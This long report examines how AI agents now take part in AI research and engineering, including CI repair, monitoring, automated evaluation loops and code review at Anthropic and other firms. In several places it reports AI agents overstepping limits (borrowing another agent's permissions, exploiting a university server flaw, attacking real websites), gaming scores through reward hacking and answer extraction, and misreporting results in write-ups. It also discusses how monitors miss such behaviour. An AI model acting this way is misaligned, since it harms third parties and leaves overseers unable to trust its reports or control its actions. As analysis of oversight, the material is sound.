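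Anthropic's main repository took in about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate suggests that progress sped up much less than this roughly twelvefold increase in changes.

Lines of code are a poor measure, partly because writing code is only part of the job. An agent may also write 300 lines where an experienced engineer would have reused an existing function, and the longer version counts for more. Some of the new code is work that people would never have got round to, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. This work has some value, but presumably less than the work engineers used to put first.

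Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March it polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower.

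Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much research would gain from eight times as much code. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, Kwa found a more than twofold gain from coding agents alone in all the standard economic models considered. The result depends heavily on that assumption, because if agents write twice as many lines for the same result, the eightfold increase is really fourfold. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

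### Debugging failed checks

Unattended agents are well suited to fixing failing CI checks because the error message shows where to begin and the agent can rerun the check to see whether a fix has worked. GitHub's *One-click fixes for failing Actions with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a button that a developer can click next to a failed job. Copilot then investigates in its own cloud environment, pushes a fix to the developer's branch and asks the developer to review it. The software company Elastic built an agent into its CI process. The agent reruns the failed build steps until it finds a solution or gives up, and adds verified fixes to the original branch.

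An agent can also make a check pass without repairing anything. The coding-tool company Cursor offers template instructions for an agent that fixes CI failures. The agent should fix the bug if the latest change introduced one, propose skipping the test if it is "flaky" (it passes and fails unpredictably), and do nothing if it isn't confident of either explanation.

An unpredictable test failure may come from a real fault. Suppose the chat service still loses the last line in one answer out of twenty, whenever two processes finish in the wrong order. The test for it would fail about one time in twenty and look flaky. Skipping the test would make the build pass and leave users with the bug. Cursor's agent proposes the skip as a pull request, so a reviewer can object.

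PR Steward, which Anthropic launched in beta in November 2026, takes over more of the work on an open pull request. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), it fixes failing CI checks, resolves merge conflicts (where two changes alter the same code) and responds to comments from people or other review tools. After each push, it posts a note on what it changed and how to undo it. Developers can redirect it in a comment or stop it by writing "@claude stop".

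The tool is not allowed to approve or merge a pull request. But once an administrator has switched it on for a repository, it can start work without a developer asking. An engineer could therefore open a pull request in the evening and find in the morning that the code has changed several times.

PR Steward often acts on comments from Anthropic's own reviewing agent, so the two agents can pass a change back and forth, with each fix giving the reviewer something new to criticise. Administrators can cap monthly spending on both agents, which limits the cost of such an exchange but doesn't improve the result. According to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, Anthropic warns that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

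### Live incidents and mass repairs

During a live incident, there may be no failing test to start from. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it isolated an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect.

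The problem was obscure but well suited to an agent, because a crash is easy to recognise and changing one setting at a time is tedious but dependable. Success is less certain when the fault is harder to pin down. In May 2026, Anthropic put Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks at 76%, as judged by another Claude. OpenAI's success rates also vary by task, with agents much better at monitoring training runs than at writing serving code.

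Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments at which researchers, working on problems such as a training run that kept crashing, had taken a detour. Various models saw the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. This suggests that an agent could have spared researchers some of their detours, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement overall, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

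When an alert goes off at Anthropic, an agent reads the production logs, looks for the cause, writes a report and sometimes drafts a fix. It cannot deploy the fix. Clinton lists only three permissions for it: writing documents, posting in company channels and reading production logs.

After a model upgrade, the agent asked another Claude on Slack, which could write code, to push the fix, though nobody had told it to do this. A human review gate caught the change. The security team had restricted what the agent could do directly but had left it free to ask other agents for help, so in effect it had some of those agents' permissions too. Clinton now advises security chiefs to count access to other agents as part of an agent's own access.

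Some debugging involves the same kind of fault in hundreds of places. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of API errors a thousand times rarer. (An API is the interface through which other programs use a service.) The engineer overseeing Claude estimated that a person would have needed four years, or about four fixes a week. That pace is believable for someone working through unfamiliar code, though the estimate is one person's guess.

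The drop in errors is better evidence that the fixes worked than the number of fixes, because 800 useless changes would not have produced it. But some of the fixes could have caused different problems elsewhere that an error count would not include. Claude was shipping about 27 fixes a day, and one engineer could hardly have studied each one closely.

At OpenAI, too, the decline in help-channel posts suggests that researchers now ask an agent instead of a colleague for help with more of their broken experiments.

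### What replaced approval at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic's monitors made more than a billion decisions about the roughly 30,000 agents on its main internal platform. At five seconds each, those decisions would have required about 8,700 people working full time.

A monitor checks every action before it runs, and it blocked about one in 47,000, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. That is about 21,000 blocks in a month, or 700 a day.

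Anthropic gives three examples of actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small units of running software) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. A third needed read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full administrative control. All three agents were trying to complete a task but chose a much more drastic step than it required.

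The monitor that examines records afterwards flags one or two in every thousand, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). It raises roughly 100,000 flags a week, so it must examine 50 to 100 million records in that time.

People see only about 50 of those flags a week, or one in 2,000, and an automated review dismisses the rest. If it wrongly dismissed one flag in a thousand, it would miss about 100 real problems a week, twice the number of flags that people see. Clinton's team logs every tool call, automated approval and message between agents, so investigators could still go back to those problems if they had a reason to look.

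The low rate of blocking could also mean either that the agents rarely do anything wrong, which is Anthropic's view, or that the monitor fails to recognise much of what they do wrong. Anthropic proposes three measures for monitoring: coverage (how much of the agents' activity is checked), latency (how quickly the monitors respond) and escalation (how many cases they pass on). These cannot settle the question, because a monitor could do well on all three and still misjudge the activity it checks.

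The direct way to measure the miss rate is to plant harmful actions and count how many get through, as Apollo did with auto mode. Apollo found a 7% miss rate, but that figure doesn't carry over to ordinary work, because Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Clinton's team tests new reviewing agents in a similar way, by trying to get malicious changes past them. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk assessors have. Those evaluators would be well placed to run such tests on the internal monitors and publish the miss rate.

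## Running evaluations and judging their results

Apollo's evaluation of auto mode involved choosing which attacks to plant, running the classifier on the altered records, and counting the attacks it let through. Someone also had to decide whether the 7% miss rate was low enough for a given use, such as a default setting.

Running and scoring evaluations are the most automated of these jobs. Continuous integration systems have long done both for ordinary software, and agents can now set up experiments, read the results and start the next experiment. People still do most of the choosing and deciding, but the jobs overlap because every scoring rule depends on someone's choice about what matters.

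That choice can change which model scores higher. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over a logic benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discards the model's reasoning after each action, and 38.3% in OpenAI's set-up, which keeps it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% under the official conditions. OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures the surrounding software as well as the model, while the benchmark's designers want to test the model without aids. Both positions are reasonable, and better scoring software would not settle which to adopt.

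### The keep-or-revert loop

Evaluation needs the least human attention when an agent can use the score to choose its own next step. The agent makes one change, runs a short test, and compares a fixed metric with the best result so far. If the metric has improved, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it undoes it and tries something else. Nobody has to approve each round because the rule for keeping or undoing a change is set in advance.

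*autoresearch*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), is a small but complete example in which an agent tries to improve the code that trains a small language model on a single GPU, a chip used for AI. The project has three files that matter. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation code, and the agent may not edit it. The second contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions in ordinary English, and the human edits only that one.

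The metric is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it has not trained on. For a text of N bytes, split into chunks t₁, t₂ and so on, it is

bits per byte = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(tᵢ)

where p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the chunk that actually came next. A chunk to which the model gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and a chunk at one eighth costs three, so lower totals are better. Dividing by bytes keeps the scores comparable between models that split text into larger or smaller chunks.

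Every training run lasts five minutes, not counting start-up. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 while the user sleeps. In an example run reproduced in *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* (Garry's List), the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. One of the first changes halved the amount of text the model processes before each update. This fitted more updates into the five minutes and lowered the metric, so the agent kept the change.

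The same example shows a weakness of the loop, because more frequent updates may help in a five-minute run but do nothing in a month-long run. Karpathy also accepts that the loop finds the best model one user's hardware can train in five minutes, so results from different machines are not comparable.

If each change gets only one run, chance can also make a useless change score slightly better or a useful one slightly worse. Garry's List describes the rejected changes as "correctly discarded", but a single run of each cannot establish that.

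Karpathy suggests turning off the agent's permission prompts before starting. The project's documentation puts the evaluation file off limits but describes no lock on it, so an agent running without prompts could presumably edit the file. Anthropic's playbook is stricter and includes a script that blocks edits to a test.

### The loop in a working product

In *Closing the Auto-Research Loop*, Wu and Hsieh (2026) used a similar loop on the model that ranks accommodation in searches at the travel company Trip.com. Their single metric is the average of six AUC scores, covering three kinds of user behaviour in two kinds of search. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen result that the user acted on, for example by clicking, above a randomly chosen one that the user ignored. The agents compute the average offline, from seven days of stored records, so no customer sees an experiment.

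Agents propose changes, write the code, schedule the training jobs and read the results. Three models from different companies vote on which idea to try next and whether to keep a change. A human scientist breaks the tie when they disagree, which happened in a small fraction of decisions. Wu and Hsieh credit the metric, more than any of the agents, with letting the loop run without human approval at each step.

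The human-designed model had raised the metric by 0.118 percentage points in about a month. The loop added another 0.083 in about a week, using roughly 11 times as much GPU time. All these figures come from single runs, and Wu and Hsieh concede that one of the loop's gains, 0.002, is too small to distinguish from chance. They also had no human team working with the same extra computing power, so the comparison with human work is rough.

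A strict keep-or-revert rule would have discarded the loop's best idea. The agents had joined five separate records of a user's behaviour into one long sequence, and the new model scored worse than the human design. Instead of reverting the change, they tested whether the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) was too high. With a lower rate, the model scored much better than the human design. A person also has to choose the threshold for how long the system persists with a failing change.

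Some changes improved the metric but were wrong. In one kind of bug, the agent's code silently made the model larger, which can raise the score without improving the design. The long sequence also needs about five times as much computation in one part of the model, which the metric doesn't measure. Wu and Hsieh therefore regard a code audit as essential and have the agents write readable notes on each version for people to check. The scientist no longer approves each step but still has to read the work before the company can rely on it. The final model then went into Trip.com's usual release process, bundled with other changes.

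### Anthropic's tests with a fixed target

Anthropic gives each new model the same small research task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it, and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached a speed-up of about 52-fold. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

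The 52-fold figure depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative because the task stayed the same. Checking correctness matters as much as measuring speed, because a model could get the fastest time by writing code that skips the training. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest, in which three models tried to cut the time needed to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy. Claude Fable 5 achieved the fastest time and also exploited gaps in the rules the most.

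A more open problem was the subject of Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. People may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. To study this with today's models, researchers let a weak model label training examples, mistakes included, and train a stronger model on those labels. They then measure how close the stronger model gets to what it could have achieved with correct labels:

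performance gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong student's, and C is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. If W is 60%, C is 80% and S is 75%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between W and C.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat data and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own sandbox and could share findings and code with the others. The agents designed and ran every experiment, and a remote server scored their predictions so that they had no access to the correct answers.

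People contributed mostly at the beginning, when they picked the problem, built the scoring, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. They also did worse with a fixed workflow, because it led them to run full-scale experiments before trying an idea in a small test.

The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so a high score might partly reflect adaptation to that test. The researchers therefore tried the two best methods on other data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse.

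When one of the agents' methods was applied to Claude Sonnet 4, a production-scale model, it produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78, so the method that recovered 0.97 may never have been tested at that scale. They suspect that they set up the transfer poorly. They also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with.

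Several agents found ways to score well without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it told the student model to ignore the teacher model. In coding, agents ran the programs that the student was supposed to judge. Others extracted the hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each patch. The team disqualified the entries it caught.

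A larger Anthropic study in August 2026 used more checks. Claude looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. A monitoring agent read every proposed method before it ran. The researchers excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities and kept some tests out of the loop. Claude's best methods also worked on those withheld tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

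This time there was some success with a production model. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap between an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and a perfect safety score. The version Anthropic released closed 72%. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training, which a model might well go through before release.

Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.8 check about 1,600 of the study's transcripts for cheating, and it found attempts in 39 (2.4%). Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this check caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal such attempts in their written reasoning. The check would become much less useful if later models stopped doing so.

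### How labs test a model before release

Labs run far more tests on a new model than people could score by hand. Code can score answers that are either right or wrong. To judge whether a reply was honest or an action reckless, labs often use a model grader, which is a model that reads the output and rates it against written criteria. Anthropic used a model grader to measure Claude's success rate on open-ended coding tasks.

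Automated behaviour audits generate the test as well as score it. In Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, for example, one model plays a user who puts the tested model under pressure over many turns, and another model scores the conversation. People write the scenarios' starting instructions and the scoring criteria, but they don't need to be present for the conversations.

Labs publish many of these results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises parts of the card for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time in tests of destructive actions where evaluators had written the beginning of its response, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview evading restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses.

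These numbers are far apart because they measure different things. The test measures what a model does when it is deliberately put in a bad situation. The monitoring figure is an average over everything the model did, most of it harmless, and counts only what the monitor recognised. Someone deciding on a release needs to know which kind of number they are reading.

A model grader shares the blind spots of a similar model, and it might also be partial. Anthropic has published case studies of agents that pursue their own aims, such as protecting another model or shaping an evaluation, and one of the failures is mislabelling a transcript. A lab can measure ordinary errors by having people grade a sample of the same transcripts, but a random sample could easily miss a grader that misbehaves only rarely.

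When a tested model cheats, software alone cannot settle how to score the run. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol that the model sometimes cheats, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). If a model passes a test only by cheating, counting the run as a success raises its score, and counting it as a failure lowers it.

A grader can flag runs in which the model cheated, but somebody has to decide what the score is for. A company that wants to know whether the model will finish its work honestly should count those runs as failures. An evaluator worried about what the model could do if it ignored the rules has reason to look also at the higher score that counts them as successes, although cheating on a flawed test is weak evidence that the model could do the real task.

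People are also supposed to see the most alarming cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. As with everyday monitoring, software has to find these cases first. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts in a search for models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

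### When the score is not enough

An outside check helps most when the loop cannot continue without passing it. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) audits 21 automated research systems. Seventeen of them, including autoresearch, use a single number to decide what to keep. Fifteen of the 21 rely entirely on internal validation, such as self-review, a closely related model or the benchmark they are trying to beat. The other six add checks such as verifying citations or asking a different model for a review, but none of them has to pass a truly independent check to continue.

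Wang and colleagues left specialised scientific systems out of the 21 systems they audited, but cited some as a contrast. CRISPR-GPT, which helps design gene-editing experiments, requires an expert's approval at critical points. Robin, which looks for new drugs, waits for laboratory results before it treats a candidate as validated. Wang and colleagues use the audit to argue for designs like these, but they examined how the systems work and did not measure how often their results are false. Judging results by a single number is also less harmful on some tasks than on others. Running time is almost the whole goal when an agent speeds up a program, but prediction error after five minutes of training is only a rough guide to whether a training method works well.

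Invention is harder to score, and agents have done much worse at it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the paper's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI accounted for how much the method slowed training. Fable's method did not improve performance.

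The agents' reports made their results look better than they were. When the agents stopped making progress, both repeated almost identical training runs and took the best score. If a method has no effect and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten runs will still be about 1.5 points too high on average. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, but Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's did not mention them at all.

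Someone who read only the write-ups would have approved a false result. Epoch AI's researchers caught it because they checked the submissions and transcripts themselves. If every result needs that much checking, delegating the research saves much less time than one would expect from the number of experiments.

Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training did better but still did not match it, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also lists a November test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None of the models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

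Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents without a metric. They took the research questions from two unpublished conference papers and gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 in model credits, plus GPU time, to answer each one. The conference papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would any submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

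The agents were worse at acting on reviews than the AI reviewers were at judging the work. The agents submitted drafts dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing with the same unpromising approach. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. An agent in a keep-or-revert loop would at least have had to undo a change that scored badly, but these agents had to decide for themselves how to respond to a bad review.

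Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all of the same failures when run on one of the questions, so they don't seem peculiar to one model. It's not clear that ordinary peer review would have been more reliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

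Adding agents does not necessarily make the results more trustworthy. Anthropic has found that teams of agents working towards a common goal produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

This matters for projects like the weak-to-strong study, where nine agents shared findings and code. Sharing could spread a trick for inflating scores as quickly as a good idea. If all nine agents then report high scores, their results are not independent confirmations, and a reviewing agent that reads the same notes may not be independent either.

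### Evaluations that reached real websites

An evaluation can also do harm while it runs. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including several sites run by US federal, state or local agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as instructed.

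During one evaluation, a university's public analysis tool returned an error to Claude Mythos Preview. The model found a script on the university's server that returned any file requested, used it to read the script's code, found a security flaw in that code, and ran commands on the server to complete its calculation. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form but stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

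Haiku also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and did not mean to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam when it arrived on 18 July, but Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September.

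Anthropic considers the effects minimal, and much less serious than earlier incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. In those incidents, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to released products, because the evaluations were meant to test what they could do without them.

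After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that the company has stopped using some public evaluations and moved others offline. In tests, new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe web actions stopped all the reported cases. This result is encouraging but limited, because Anthropic already knew about those cases when it ran the tests, and the next workaround may look different.

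Anthropic is also fixing or removing training environments that reward models for getting around tool restrictions. If a training task gives credit only for finishing, a model that evades a restriction scores higher than one that stops and reports the problem. Training on those scores would reinforce the persistence that later caused trouble on real websites.

Suspending internet access makes evaluations safer but less realistic, particularly for a model that people will use to browse the web. The suspension also covers only the evaluations that Anthropic runs itself. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October involving Trajectory Labs, the company that had tested auto mode against prompt injection. During an alignment evaluation, agents probed Epoch AI's live website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but did not reach any private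 data.

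## Reviewing and merging code changes

Review is the last check on a change that an agent has written and tested before it joins the shared code and can affect other people. At Anthropic, agents now produce far more changes than people could read. Changes to the company's main codebase reached 30,000 a day in September 2026, up from 2,500 in May. If a person needed ten minutes to review each change, one day's changes at the September level would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight hours each, compared with about 52 people at the May level. Even at one minute per change, which is too little for anything but a trivial edit, the September volume would take more than 60 people working all day.

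The seven Anthropic engineers who built Scion, the system that now stores the company's main codebase, no longer read every line and instead review the intent of each change, according to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」*. They often had to stop Claude when it broke a core design constraint or built something too elaborate. Reviewers who check intent can catch such mistakes, but they probably won't notice a wrong line in a sensible design.

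Smaller organisations have the same problem. In a survey of 239 reviewers for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% reported more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software company where pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

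### How the Claude Code team reviews a change

The Claude Code team keeps its code in a separate repository. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the team's process as of 15 October 2026. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, and with no rise in incidents or reverts (changes that undo earlier ones). It tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they leave and how long the pull request waits for them. If incidents or reverts rise, the team concludes that it has only moved human work from reviewing to repairing.

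Claude and a second agent check the work before the pull request opens. CI then repeats the tests on every platform, and a failure blocks the merge.

Several reviewing agents then look for bugs in parallel, checking the change against its stated purpose and the whole repository. Other agents, called verifiers, vote on each suspected bug. The system posts comments only on bugs that enough verifiers accept, with the most serious first, and discards remarks that are only about style. A separate security review follows. An open finding from either review blocks the merge until the author fixes the problem or explains why it needs no fix. This is stricter than Anthropic's playbook for customers, in which an agent's findings block nothing by themselves.

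Next, a classifier reads the change and assigns a risk tier. @IT gives examples of each.

| Risk tier | Examples | Human approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal-only features, additions that stay switched off until someone enables them | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the auto-updater and system prompts | One |
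| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

Even when a change's tier doesn't require human review, a second classifier can still require it. Some parts of the code always need human review, including billing, the auto-updater and the CI files, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* by the developer paddo (2026). An agent's approval never counts as human approval.

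Approved changes enter a merge queue, which adds each one to the latest version of the shared code and reruns all the checks. This catches pairs of changes that work separately but break the product together. Anthropic can't use such a queue for its main codebase, where thousands of changes merge in parallel, so it focuses there on running automated tests after the merge and before deployment.

A person may need to do little to get a small documentation fix merged. In one case described by Help Net Security, a page about one of Anthropic's APIs had confused a customer by implying that an administrator's key could retrieve usage data for Pro and Team plans. A product manager asked Claude Tag whether anyone was already fixing it, and Claude Tag opened a pull request with a correction. The reviewing agents found no reason to block it, a documentation reviewer signed off, and Claude Approvals,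 an agent that applies a team's approval policy, passed it. The correction merged that evening. Help Net Security does not say whether the documentation reviewer was a person. If the reviewer was, the fix received more human attention than the low tier requires.

Suppose an agent rewrites the code that enforces Claude Code's permission rules, and the classifier puts the change in the high tier. The agents run the same tests and reviews as before, but two people must then approve the change. The author will already have dealt with whatever Claude found, so the two reviewers can focus on whether the new rules are the right ones. After the merge, Anthropic's staff would normally use the new code before customers do.

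This arrangement depends heavily on the classifier, because a dangerous change that it rates as low-risk may merge without human review. For example, if the classifier rated one in a hundred dangerous changes as low-risk, two out of every 200 would skip human review and merge unless the second classifier or a reviewing agent stopped them. The team also has no circuit breaker, which would automatically tighten the approval rules when reverts or incidents rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person.

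Agents can also get stuck in review. One internal pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in a single night. The team traced the code that the reviewer kept criticising and found that about 59% of it had been there since the first round, so the reviewer had mostly been finding old bugs a few at a time.

Under the team's revised rules for repeat reviews, the reviewer stops after three rounds and prompts the author to rethink the change. The share of internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. Reporting fewer real bugs could also produce these numbers, so the team tests the reviewer every day on past changes that caused incidents or had to be reverted.

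### From reporting bugs to approving changes

When Anthropic introduced its reviewing agents to customers in March 2026, it did not let them approve code changes. Approval was "still a human call", according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. The company was already running the tool on nearly every one of its own pull requests, and the share that received substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%. Many of the 84% that received none before the tool may not have needed any, but the figure suggests that human review was often light even before agents wrote most of the code.

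Anthropic's course for customers, *AI in the PR review loop*, likewise has a code owner approve each change. By October, however, code owners in Anthropic's own repositories could decide which low-risk changes merged on automated checks alone. Clinton describes a similar step in the company's security reviews of new projects. Once the security team trusted Claude's assessments, it let other teams approve their own launches if Claude rated the risk low enough.

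Claude Ship, which Anthropic launched on 23 November, offers customers a similar arrangement. It combines the existing reviewer with PR Steward, which repairs pull requests but cannot approve them, and Claude Approvals, which can approve them. A team writes its approval policy in ordinary language and stores it as a file in the repository. Claude Approvals applies the policy to each change, using the reviewer's findings or classifiers the team defines, and either approves the change or sends it to a person. If the team has also enabled GitHub's automatic merging, a change can go from pull request to merged code without human involvement, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) explains.

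A change that loosens the rules in the policy file would affect every later pull request, so it would make sense for a team to require a person to approve any edit to that file.

Teams can also decide whether the developer who created a change counts towards the required human approvals, according to Spargo in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*. If a team requires one approval and lets the developer supply it, an engineer could ask an agent for a change and be the only person to look at it. This still satisfies separation of duties if the agent counts as the maker, but the rule no longer guarantees that a second person sees the change.

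Anthropic warns that Claude Approvals can miss bugs and advises most customers to begin in observe-only mode, according to ITPro. In this mode, the tool reports what it would have decided but approves nothing. A team can compare its decisions with those of their own reviewers before relying on it. But if those reviewers approve nearly everything, a tool that approved everything would agree with them almost every time. A better trial would include some changes with known faults.

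The web-hosting company Vercel introduced automatic approval in stages. Its agent first rated the risk of pull requests without affecting them, while the company adjusted the instructions for about three weeks until the ratings were accurate enough. The agent then posted its ratings and reasons, and engineers could mark them as wrong. Vercel let it approve low-risk changes only after these two stages. High-risk changes still need a person's approval, and engineers can request human review of any change. More than half of the changes in Vercel's largest codebase now merge without human review, according to its *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*.

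Other large firms let software approve code. At the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, up to seven specialised agents examine a change, and a coordinating agent combines their findings. The system approves clean code and blocks merges when it finds serious problems, according to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026).

Meta's system, RADAR, excludes certain changes from consideration, including changes to code covered by US financial-reporting law and changes that a reviewer has already rejected. A separate Meta system rewrites existing code and generates about 3,000 changes a week. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) lists further limits on that system: a check of each procedure's record over the previous 60 days, a cap of 2,000 changes a day, and a permanent ban on procedures that have caused problems.

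### What a required signature guarantees

Many organisations still want a person to approve every change. Google DeepMind says that a person checks each change before release, and Anthropic acknowledged at the launch of Claude Ship that most teams want this approval. The rule is attractive because it doesn't depend on a classifier's judgement of risk, but it is harder to establish whether the person reads the code.

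At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment stayed at around 50%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

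This company had far more code to review but only 50% more reviewers, so people probably read each change less closely than before. An approval without comments may still follow a careful reading, because good code often needs no comment.

An approval under a person's name may have been submitted by an agent. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines 786 merged pull requests at a financial technology startup, about 84% of which involved agents. Many of the agents worked through the account of the team's lead, who also wrote the study. While the startup restricted merging, agent sessions submitted all 86 of that account's approvals. Agent sessions also issued 262 of the account's 317 merges and set up automatic merging for another 24.

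The lead may have read some of those changes and then told an agent to record the approval. The count doesn't distinguish these from changes that an agent approved and no person had read. For a signature to show that a person approved a change, a firm would need to give agents their own accounts and stop them from using a person's credentials to approve anything.

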